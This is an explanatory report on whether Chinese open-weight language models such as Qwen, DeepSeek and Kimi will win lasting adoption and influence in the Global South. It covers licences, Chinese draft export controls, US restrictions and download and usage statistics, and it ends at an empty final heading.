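# Will Chinese open-weight AI models win lasting adoption and influence in the Global South?

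## What Chinese labs release, and on what terms

Chinese open-weight models are AI systems, mostly large language models, that companies in China publish as files for anyone to download. The best known come from Alibaba (the Qwen family), DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (Kimi). Since 2025 these models have led the world in downloads and in the number of adapted versions others build from them. Many officials and technologists, in Washington as well as Beijing, expect that lead to bring China lasting market share and political influence, especially in the Global South (loosely, the developing and emerging economies of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East). Sceptics answer that a company that gives away a model keeps little influence over the people who download it. How much it keeps depends partly on what it releases and on what terms.

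### What the user gets

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model for any purpose. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that this includes cyberattacks. Most people download the file from Hugging Face, an American website. They can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, to make a derivative that is better at Swahili, say, or at reading medical records. The original maker does not see what they type and cannot switch off their copy.

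An open-weight release offers less than open-source software usually does. A programmer with a program's source code can read how it works and rebuild it. Someone with a model's weights can run and alter the model, but usually lacks the training data and so cannot reproduce the model or check what it learned from. Chinese companies, ministries and official texts on the subject nonetheless call open-weight releases "open source" (*kaiyuan*).

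Most people who use AI do so through a chatbot app, which runs on the maker's computers under the maker's rules, and never handle the model's weights. Software developers more often pay for an API, a connection through which their program sends requests to a model on someone else's servers. They pay by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. Closed models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, are available only through an app or an API, and the maker or an authorised host can raise the price or cut a customer off. If a model's weights are open, a cloud company with no tie to the maker can also download the model and sell access to it. A bank in Nairobi might use a Chinese model through an American host without its data ever passing through China.

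Running the largest models privately takes expensive hardware. The file for Moonshot's Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Willison (2026). That is more than the combined memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips, a common server configuration. Webster estimates that the hardware for running the most capable open models at full capacity costs millions of dollars. The right to run a model privately is therefore worth most to those who can afford the hardware, and many others will end up paying a provider for API access.

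### The DeepSeek moment

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab that grew out of a hedge fund, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell a work as long as they keep the copyright notice. R1 was a reasoning model, meaning it worked through a problem in written steps before answering. On tests of mathematics and coding, it came close to OpenAI's o1, a closed model. DeepSeek had put the computing cost of the final training run for R1's base model at under $6 million, excluding research, staff and the purchase of chips.

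On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because R1, a cheap and capable model, made investors doubt how many chips the AI industry would need. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. In February Xi Jinping invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with China's leading entrepreneurs. Webster thinks R1 revealed a smaller gap between Chinese and American AI than people abroad had assumed, and that this probably surprised many officials in Beijing too. For developing countries the appeal was more practical. Within days of Nvidia's fall, India's technology minister announced that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, which OpenAI's closed models did not allow.

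Alibaba has published Qwen weights since 2023. Baidu, whose chief executive had long argued for closed models, released the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 series in June 2025, and Moonshot released those of Kimi K2 in July. MiniMax and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, also published weights that summer.

A year later Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the same model with much more computing used in the last stage of training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot offered it through its apps and API from 23 October 2026 and released the weights in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, scored K3.1 Pro at 55 on launch day, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of every other American model. Willison (2026), in *Introducing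 Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no model with open weights, or with weights about to be released, had scored so high relative to the frontier before. In August Webster had described a consensus in Silicon Valley that the best Chinese open models were about six months behind.

### Why give the weights away

Training such a model is expensive, and publishing it lets other companies sell it. Labs publish anyway, partly for attention. A Moonshot engineer, explaining K2's release in 2025, gave reputation as the first reason and said the model would have gone largely unnoticed as a closed service from a little-known company. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that publishing research and models earned a company respect and attracted talented people, and that keeping a technology closed gave only a temporary advantage. Webster adds that start-ups also hope to attract investors, having seen how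 open release improved DeepSeek's reputation.

Outsiders also improve what they download. The Moonshot engineer said that within a day of K2's release, volunteers had made compressed versions and versions for other hardware that the company lacked the staff to produce. A lab can study that work and use it in its next model.

Limited access to chips is another reason for Chinese labs to release open weights. American export controls limit how many advanced chips the labs can buy, and chips used to serve customers are unavailable for training the next model. Open weights let other companies serve some of those customers on their own machines. Customers still wanted to pay Moonshot after it released Kimi K2.5 in early 2026, but the company could not serve all of them. Its annual recurring revenue passed $100 million within about a month, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual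 recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026), while API capacity ran so short that some business clients offered tens of millions of dollars in commitments to get priority.

Alibaba's position is different because it owns a large cloud business. Developers who like Qwen may later rent Alibaba's servers, which gives the company a reason to publish good models. The cloud business also gives it a reason to hold back the best ones, and Webster thinks this is probably why Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own API.

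### The terms tighten

The early releases carried few conditions. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai released many of their models under the MIT licence or the similar Apache 2.0 licence, both of which allow free commercial use. Moonshot's July 2025 licence for K2, archived in ScanCode LicenseDB, added one condition to the MIT text. Companies had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently on any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, but they did not have to pay a fee.

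A company that sells access to Kimi K3 as a service must sign a separate paid agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in total revenue over any twelve months. The newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it, from Amazon Web Services down to small firms that only rent out chips. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT cites a Reuters report that Moonshot is asking for up to 30% of revenue in some of these agreements. The clause does not apply to a ministry or hospital that runs K3 on its own machines for its own staff, but a telecoms company in Jakarta or Lagos that wanted to resell K3 to local businesses would probably have to negotiate with Moonshot first.

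Alibaba moved the same way. With Qwen 3.8 it went back to publishing the weights of its largest "Max" models, Webster writes, and asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue. MiniMax went further with its M2.7 model and barred commercial use without written permission, according to Old Zhang's AI Learning, in *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*

DeepSeek has not followed Moonshot. The magazine writer Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026) notes in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that DeepSeek released V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, under the unmodified MIT licence. A host that dislikes Moonshot's terms can therefore use DeepSeek's model instead, which limits what Moonshot can charge. New terms also apply only to new releases, so anyone who downloaded an older Qwen model under Apache 2.0 can keep using it under that licence.

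### Beijing's draft export controls

The Chinese government has begun to set its own terms. On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the catalogue of those whose export China bans or restricts. Reuters had reported in July that officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Rong also notes that in April 2026 Beijing blocked Meta's agreed purchase of Manus, a start-up that had built an AI agent in China and then moved to Singapore.

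An exporter of restricted technology needs a licence. By Rong's account, a large model falls into the restricted class if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

A model trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" also falls in the restricted class, and one trained on "core data", the most sensitive category, may not leave China at all.

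The draft controls are much more lenient toward open releases. In its published answers to reporters, the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) said that technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers would stay outside the controls. Future open-source releases would receive automatic licences, so a company could in effect export as soon as it filed. Caixin (财新网, 2026) interprets the draft the same way in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术*. Rong applied the rules to four leading models, and the table adds Kimi K3.1 Pro.

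| Model | Parameters | A condition it meets | Weights | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size | Public since July 2026 | Outside the controls |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Size, and probably ranking | Public since November 2026 | Registration duty at release |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion | Size | Public | Open version outside the controls |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Ranking | Public | Outside the controls |
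| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Size | Closed | Restricted |

The two Kimi models cross the line on size alone, but it is doubtful that they also cross it on training. K3.1 Pro is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only some of its parameters, about 104 billion, to process each token. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. By that rule, the model would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, roughly ten times what Moonshot used for K2, though the heavy final stage of training would add to the operation count. The ranking condition is easier to meet, since K3.1 Pro placed second in October, although Rong does not name the league table that officials would use.

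Moonshot published K3 in July, well before the draft, but it published K3.1 Pro's weights while the ministries were still taking comments, which they did until 15 November. The automatic licences did not yet exist, but a temporary duty to register was in force. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register first on a commerce ministry website, and the duty lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. The occasions for registering include selling ownership of a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad and passing control of its owner to foreigners, according to the full text of the ministry's answers, which CCTV News (央视新闻, 2026) carried as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*. Companies judge for themselves whether they are covered. Posting weights on an American website with a licence open to the whole world looks like licensing a technology for use abroad.

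DeepSeek and MiniMax seem to have read it that way. On 22 October a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that both had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas (ChinaTechNews.com, *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control*, 2026). The same account assured AI companies that they could carry on selling as usual (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). It is unclear whether Moonshot registered K3.1 Pro.

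The draft changes little for customers abroad as long as labs keep publishing their models. It does not cover apps and APIs, even when the model behind them is restricted. The controls would apply if a government wanted to install an unpublished top model in its own data centre or, as Rong notes, bought a complete Chinese computing centre with 10,000 or more AI chips. The ministry has promised easier terms for members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which is part of Beijing's AI diplomacy.

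Still, registration and automatic licences give the state a chance to block the next release. Webster expects it to do so only if security risks that it cannot reduce in other ways outweigh the economic and reputational gains. Webster thinks it entirely possible that the danger of cyberattacks on Chinese interests will one day outweigh those gains, and that proof a model could help make a new pathogen might also prompt new controls. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents at home will lead to controls, because the authorities already watch them closely. Officials may also believe that they will have some warning of dangerous abilities, because American labs tend to reach them first.

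### Use, lasting use and influence

People who talk about Chinese AI "winning" the Global South often treat three questions as one. The first is whether people there use the models. Download counts are weak evidence of use, because someone can download a model and never run it, while a single copy on a server can answer millions of requests.

It is unclear whether developers will keep using Chinese models. A developer who picks Qwen this year because it is cheap and good may switch next year for the same reasons, and with open weights there is no contract to break. But a company that has fine-tuned a model on its own records and built its software around it may prefer to stay with the same model family.

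The last question is whether use, even lasting use, benefits China. It might bring soft power, which is influence through attraction and goodwill. Webster suggests that people who build on Chinese technology may come to view the country more favourably. It is harder to gain leverage, which is the ability to make others comply because they depend on something you can withhold or change. Neither Moonshot nor Beijing can withhold a file that is already on a server in Brazil, though they can withhold the next version, the hosted service or a hosting licence. How much that matters depends on how easily the user in Brazil could do without them.

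## The case that adoption will bring China influence, and the case against it

The people who expect Chinese models to bring China influence include Chinese officials, American politicians who want a hard line on China, and American engineers who want the US to publish better open models. They disagree about whether that influence is welcome and what to do about it. The doubters are fewer, and most of them start from the technical point that one language model is easy to replace with another.

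### Beijing's offer

The Chinese government called AI an "international public good" in its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. Economists use the term "public good" for something that does not run out as more people use it and that its provider cannot stop anyone from using. Open weights come close to meeting this definition, unlike a subscription to a closed American model.

A year later Xi Jinping launched the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members include Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa, Senegal, Pakistan and Russia, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Xi promised to help the Global South "bridge the AI and digital divides" and to prevent "new historical injustice in AI". China also plans to offer some 5,000 training places through cooperation centres in bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN and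 BRICS, the group of large emerging economies.

Chinese open-weight models appeal to governments partly because the American alternative looks unreliable. A government that builds on a closed American model depends on one company's prices and on Washington's goodwill. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma notes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that Washington capped the developing world's access to computing power in January 2025 and dropped the cap by May. A ministry that runs a Chinese model on its own server is at least protected from such sudden changes.

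Beijing hopes to turn the goodwill into a say over international AI rules. Chatham House thinks its diplomacy would win little support without models as good as Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced just before the Shanghai conference opened. The rules would reflect Chinese priorities. Xi wants AI to stay under human control, which in China effectively means control by party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration.

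Some Chinese texts are blunter about the purpose. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written of combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Both quotations appear in a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, and the committees chose them to support a case against Beijing. The researchers' phrase shows that some people in the Chinese system think about open models much as American critics of those models do, though it is not state policy.

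Membership of WAICO is weak evidence that the strategy works, because a government that hedges between China and the United States can join, accept the training places and still buy American cloud services. In mid-2025 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described Brazil and Indonesia as the kind of large country that tends to hedge. Indonesia, for example, has long welcomed Chinese investment but prefers the United States as a security partner.

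### What Washington fears

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in the same week of July 2025 as Beijing's. The administration argued that open models have "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers worldwide could adopt them as standards, and it wanted America to have "leading open models founded on American values". Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, point out that this was a shift for the United States, where the emphasis had been on closed models. They see open models as an important part of how each country now uses soft power.

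Ngor Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, sets out the economic side of the worry through two feedback loops, one digital and one physical. In the digital loop, a Chinese lab publishes a model, developers everywhere adapt it, and other labs build on the results to publish better models, which attract more developers. In the physical loop, Chinese factories, logistics firms and robot makers install small specialised models. Using these models produces data that nobody could collect from the web, which helps improve the next version. A model that inspects parts on a production line needs few advanced chips, so Luong thinks American export controls do little to slow the physical loop. If both loops continue, the United States could lose the global user base and, with it, the ability to set technical standards.

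But only the digital loop involves users abroad. A clinic in Dakar that runs Qwen on its own computer sends nothing back to Alibaba unless its staff publish what they build. The argument is therefore a better explanation of how openness strengthens Chinese AI than of how it would give China leverage over Senegal.

Kyle Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, puts more weight on price. Chan estimates that users get about 90% of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost. Chinese companies have already used similar offers to take market share from American ones in cars and consumer electronics.

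The two House committees fear that companies in the United States will come to depend on Chinese models. They spent seven months examining how American companies use them, drawing on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They compare the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small rural carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees think the models will be harder to remove, since a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

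### What Washington has done

American officials have so far restricted what the government itself buys and which chips Chinese labs can use. Four measures are in force:

- In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to purge DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, as Sharma notes.
- Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has barred Alibaba and Baidu from defence contracts as Chinese military companies. Alibaba denied military ties and threatened to sue, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026).
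- In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they had, including other companies' products developed with DeepSeek. It published the order only in October. Agencies can request exceptions, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).
- Since 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department has required licences for Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres, as reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

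The US administration has hesitated over steps that would hurt private companies or anger Beijing. An interagency panel approved putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, which would require American suppliers to get a licence before selling to it. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and its models have continued to spread. Officials have also reportedly considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

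Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese labs found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In November officials were discussing a rule to make companies declare on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Reuters's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), though it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Reuters had reported in September that the government itself used a Chinese model, made by Alibaba, to help people search proposed regulations on one of its websites.

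Congress may go further. On 1 October 2026, two representatives introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar Chinese models, and software built on them, from the whole federal government. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the Senate's draft of the 2027 defence bill would extend the Pentagon's ban to ten Chinese developers and to derivatives of their models. Neither bill had become law by mid-October.

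None of this stops a ministry in Nairobi from downloading Qwen. The US government relies mainly on persuasion there, and the State Department has begun telling other governments about distillation by Chinese AI developers.

### Better American models instead of bans

Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher who worked at the Allen Institute for AI, shares the worry about Chinese influence but wants a different remedy. In August 2025 he launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), which called for at least one American lab devoted to open models, with 10,000 or more leading chips. The project publishes download figures to show how far American open models have fallen behind.

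Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations made a related argument after Moonshot released Kimi K3, in a letter warning Washington against broad restrictions on open models, Sharma reports. Several of them have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips if more organisations run their own models, whoever trained them, and Microsoft rents out the computers to run them on. Daniels and Dohmen, who have no such interest, reach a similar conclusion. They recommend more support for American open models, incentives for companies to choose permissive licences, and recalibrated export controls.

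American labs have started to respond. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, partly because of Chinese competition. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron family and has invested about $800 million in the start-up Reflection AI, which released its first model, Beam, in October 2026. Beam has 501 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as Kimi K3, although size alone is a poor guide to quality.

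The advocates propose winning developers back with better American models, but they rarely acknowledge that this works only if developers are free to leave Chinese ones. If Lambert is right that a good American release would draw developers away, China's present lead gives it less lasting power than the download charts suggest.

### The comparison with Huawei

Sharma takes the telecoms comparison seriously but thinks most politicians who use it have drawn the wrong lesson. Americans feared that Beijing would spy through Huawei's equipment or switch it off in a war, yet nobody has publicly confirmed a case of state espionage through a Huawei backdoor. China benefited because other countries came to need its suppliers. It also gained a leading share of the patents essential to 5G and enough standing to propose a redesign of the internet at the UN's telecoms agency.

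Ethiopia lost bargaining power to a Chinese supplier even though it was trying to protect its independence. In 2006 ZTE offered it $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national network, without asking it to liberalise its economy. The government accepted because the deal left it in control, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But it had awarded enormous contracts without competition, which weakened its position so much that it later split the follow-on work between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power.

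On this account, Chinese AI companies give away model weights to sell the products and services around them. Alibaba gives away Qwen and rents out servers. Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt, launched an Arabic language model alongside it, and promised training for 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and when its latest model came out in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day. An engineer who learns on this equipment and fine-tunes Qwen on it gains skills and tools that fit the next Chinese product better than a rival's.

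A ministry can keep using an old model forever, but it will fall behind if it cannot get new releases. Sharma thinks this dependence gives a supplier more power than any backdoor, and Beijing's draft export controls show that it has at least considered managing the supply of models.

Sharma acknowledges that little of this has happened yet. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. Developers of South-East Asia's main regional models have deliberately used both American and Chinese models as starting points, and African projects for "sovereign" AI rely heavily on American clouds and grants. Sharma calls today's dependence "shallow" and suggests that a ministry that could retrain on an American model next quarter is not locked in.

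Ethiopia also had fewer choices than a government choosing an AI model has now. It regained bargaining power by bringing in a second supplier, which took years because the first had already built the network. A government that uses DeepSeek can try Qwen, Kimi or Nemotron the same day. The comparison with Ethiopia fits better where a Chinese company also builds the data centre, trains the staff and lends the money, since those are slow and expensive to replace.

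### The doubters' reply

In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, Ben Turtel, who runs an AI start-up that trains on open models, rejects the idea that widespread use lets China set standards. Moving a program from Windows to Linux, or from the iPhone to Android, once meant rewriting nearly all of it. But language models take in and produce ordinary language, so the same prompt works with many of them, and a developer using a service such as OpenRouter can often switch models by changing one setting in the code.

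That is true of a developer who only sends prompts, but a company that has fine-tuned a model must repeat the training on the new one and test the result. An automated agent that worked well with one model may also fail in odd ways with another. The House committees say that replacing derivatives can take months. Even so, the company keeps its own training data, which is the hardest part to recreate. The expense and delay will deter some companies from switching, but Alibaba cannot stop those that decide to.

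Turtel also points out that American companies host Chinese models on American servers, so the Chinese lab sees none of the data and earns nothing. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers. The point about earnings is weaker now that Moonshot wants a share of what large hosts earn from Kimi K3, but the point about data still holds. Hosting also affects leverage, because if the bank in Nairobi reaches a Chinese model through an American host, that host, rather than the Chinese lab, can cut off the bank's access.

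Some doubters think computing power matters more than models. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, argued in 2025 that Chinese models would catch up with American ones on tests, and that America's real advantage was the total computing power its companies could use to train and run AI. The Carnegie Endowment does not doubt Chinese influence, but its account of leverage supports Heim's emphasis on computing power. A cloud provider can limit or withdraw service, and a customer who leaves must pay for new infrastructure, software and training. In mid-2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google owned 59% of the world's largest class of data centres, while China could not make enough advanced chips for its own needs.

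November's chip rule is an early test of this view. People familiar with the companies told Reuters (via The Business Times) that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. Z.ai had already missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because American labs had become better at preventing distillation, and the chip rule could delay the model into 2027. If users depend on the next Chinese release, the US government can weaken that dependence by slowing the release. But Chinese labs may find ways around the shortage. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs as well as models three or four times its size.

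Turtel does see one way for cheap models to help China without making anyone dependent on them. They limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, which makes it harder for investors to justify the cost of the next American model. Subsidised Chinese factories did something similar to American manufacturers. Turtel doubts low prices will work nearly as well this time, because the largest American technology companies can pay for AI out of other profits.

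### Where the sides part

Much of the disagreement is about whether downloads lead to lasting use. Luong treats the thousands of derivatives of Chinese models as a growing ecosystem whose developers attract others. Turtel would expect the same developers to leave as soon as something better or cheaper appeared. The two predictions differ most after a strong American open release, or after a Chinese lab raises its prices. Sharma suggests watching whether South-East Asia's model builders stop mixing American and Chinese models, which would probably mean that switching has become too expensive.

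When the two camps argue over whether lasting use creates dependence, they are often talking about different products. Turtel is right about a downloaded model running on a server that its user controls. Sharma's warning applies to a government that takes the model together with Huawei's chips, a Chinese loan and Chinese-trained staff. The leverage China gains in the Global South therefore depends on how many governments buy the whole package and whether they could get the next model elsewhere.

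The sides also disagree about whether the models carry political content. The Carnegie Endowment warned that a Chinese model could change opinions without repeating propaganda. Small design choices could make its answers slightly more favourable to China and slightly less favourable to the United States, in downloaded copies as well as in the hosted service, and the effect could be large if schools used it. Carnegie presented this as a possibility and compared it to TikTok's algorithm. If Carnegie is right, the ease of switching offers little protection, because a teacher who notices nothing wrong with the answers has no reason to change models.

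## What the usage data show, and why businesses choose these models

Nobody can count the people and companies that run an open-weight model, so it is hard to test whether downloads lead to lasting use. Researchers rely instead on downloads from Hugging Face, the derivatives that developers upload there, requests that pass through OpenRouter, and visits to chatbots. Chinese models lead in downloads, derivatives and OpenRouter traffic, but DeepSeek's chatbot has a large share in only a few countries.

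### Downloads and derivatives

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. A year earlier, American models had led by 177 million to 97 million. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total in March 2026.

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a computer requests a model's file. Software teams often run automated tests that fetch a small model each time someone changes the code, so one team can generate many downloads without putting the model to real use. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026 six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral,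 Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The large models that worry US policymakers barely affect the totals. By late May Kimi K2.5 had 11.7 million downloads, while Qwen3-0.6B, small enough to run on a phone, had 108 million.

The count also leaves out use of private copies, including those that cloud companies keep, and downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. China's industry ministry gives a far higher figure of more than 10 billion downloads by July 2026, according to *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026). Ma does not explain what the ministry counted, but the figure probably includes other download sites and types of model that Lambert and Brand left out, such as image generators.

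Derivatives are better evidence of interest, because making one takes some work. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new derivatives on Hugging Face rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. They excluded copies merely converted to another format and derivatives with five or fewer downloads. But a hospital that fine-tunes Qwen on patient records will not upload the result, and many uploaded derivatives have few users. About half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads, according to Hugging Face (2026).

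### Four figures for China's share of downloads

Depending on who is counting, Chinese models have 17%, 41%, 44% or 56% of Hugging Face downloads.

The lowest figure comes from Longpre and colleagues' *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which gives China 17.1% of downloads and the United States 15.8%. The researchers counted at most one download per user per model per day, which removes many automated repeats, and credited each download to whoever uploaded the file. Many people get a compressed version of Qwen from a volunteer group, and those downloads are credited to the group rather than to China. Unaffiliated users and international groups account for 58% of the total, which lowers every country's share.

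The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* took its 44.2% from the same research project, but it gives 2.7 billion downloads for Chinese models in 2025 alone, whereas the paper counted 2.2 billion for all models over five years. The Decoder's figures must therefore include repeated downloads. Hugging Face puts China's share at 41% for the past year but doesn't explain how it treats repeats. The 56% is Lambert and Brand's 1.15 billion divided by the 2.04 billion downloads they tracked, which covered only models from Chinese, American and European organisations.

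| Source | China's share | Period | Models | Repeated downloads | Share of independent users and international groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 17.1% | August 2024 to August 2025 | All types, created in that period | One per user per model per day | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 41% | Past year, as of March 2026 | All types | Not stated | Not stated |
| The Decoder | 44.2% | 2025 | All types, in their first year | Included | 21% |
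| Lambert and Brand | 56% | November 2023 to March 2026 | About 1,500 language models | Mostly included | None |

The figures are much closer together if you compare China only with the United States. China then has 52% of the two countries' combined downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data, which use the strictest count, and 61% in both The Decoder's and Lambert and Brand's. But these shares are based on where a model comes from, not where the people downloading it live, so they can't be used to measure downloads in Africa.

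### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's figures measure how much text models process, which is closer to real use, but the Chinese share also depends on which models are counted. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models handled 72.7% of the tokens that went to OpenRouter's ten most-used open models in January 2026. A study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz counted all models, including closed ones, and found that Chinese open models averaged 13% of weekly tokens in 2025 and peaked at nearly 30% (Shah, 2025, *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*). Closed models handled about 70%.

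Chinese models' share of all tokens has since grown a lot, from 48% in mid-September, according to Yicai Global's earlier report, to 53% in the week to 22 November 2026. In that week they processed 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). These weekly counts cover Chinese models whether or not their weights are open.

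The reported gap with the United States is less reliable. For the week of 5 to 11 October, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports 86.7 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones, out of a total of 172 trillion. That leaves 66 trillion assigned to neither country. The five most-used Chinese models alone account for 82 trillion, so the country totals probably cover only the top of the ranking and miss American models further down.

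OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or through a cloud provider. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but decided against it, partly because the figures overrepresent models that have no API elsewhere. In 2025 most tokens came from rich countries and China. The four largest users were the United States, Singapore, Germany and China, in that order. Among American companies on OpenRouter, Chinese models' share tripled between mid-January and July 2026, to about 58%, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻, 2026). OpenRouter's data are therefore much better evidence about American start-ups than about the Global South.

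### How long leads last

Earlier leaders in open models lost their position quickly. In January 2024 European models, mainly those of the French company Mistral, were the starting point for 58% of new derivatives, but by February 2026 their share was 4%. Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% over the next year and a half. On OpenRouter, Llama's share of tokens among leading open models fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August, when it had dropped out of the top ten.

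But Llama kept about a tenth of new derivatives even though Meta released few new models. In May 2026, Llama 3.1 8B was almost two years old and still had more downloads than any other model of its size. Some of those downloads are automated, but others probably come from systems that work well enough for their owners to leave them alone. If Qwen declined as Llama did, many people would still be running it years later, but few would choose it for new projects.

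American labs can still attract users when they release something good. Lambert and Brand score a model by dividing its downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19 a week after release and 20 after six months. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 17 after a week and 11 after two months. DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 stayed below 1, although GLM-5 reached 20 after a month. High scores are easier to get in the two American models' size class because it had few popular models.

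These releases partly test the disagreement between Turtel, who expects developers to switch when something better appears, and Luong, who expects a growing ecosystem to keep them. The rapid uptake of gpt-oss suggests Turtel is right that developers readily try new models. But Qwen's share of derivatives kept growing after OpenAI released gpt-oss. One likely reason is that gpt-oss comes in only two sizes, while the Qwen3 family has 66 models, including many small ones that are cheap to fine-tune.

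Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, so a lab has to keep releasing models to stay ahead. Moonshot reportedly fears that American chip controls will double the time between its major releases, which would give its rivals many more chances to overtake it.

### DeepSeek's chatbot in Africa and elsewhere

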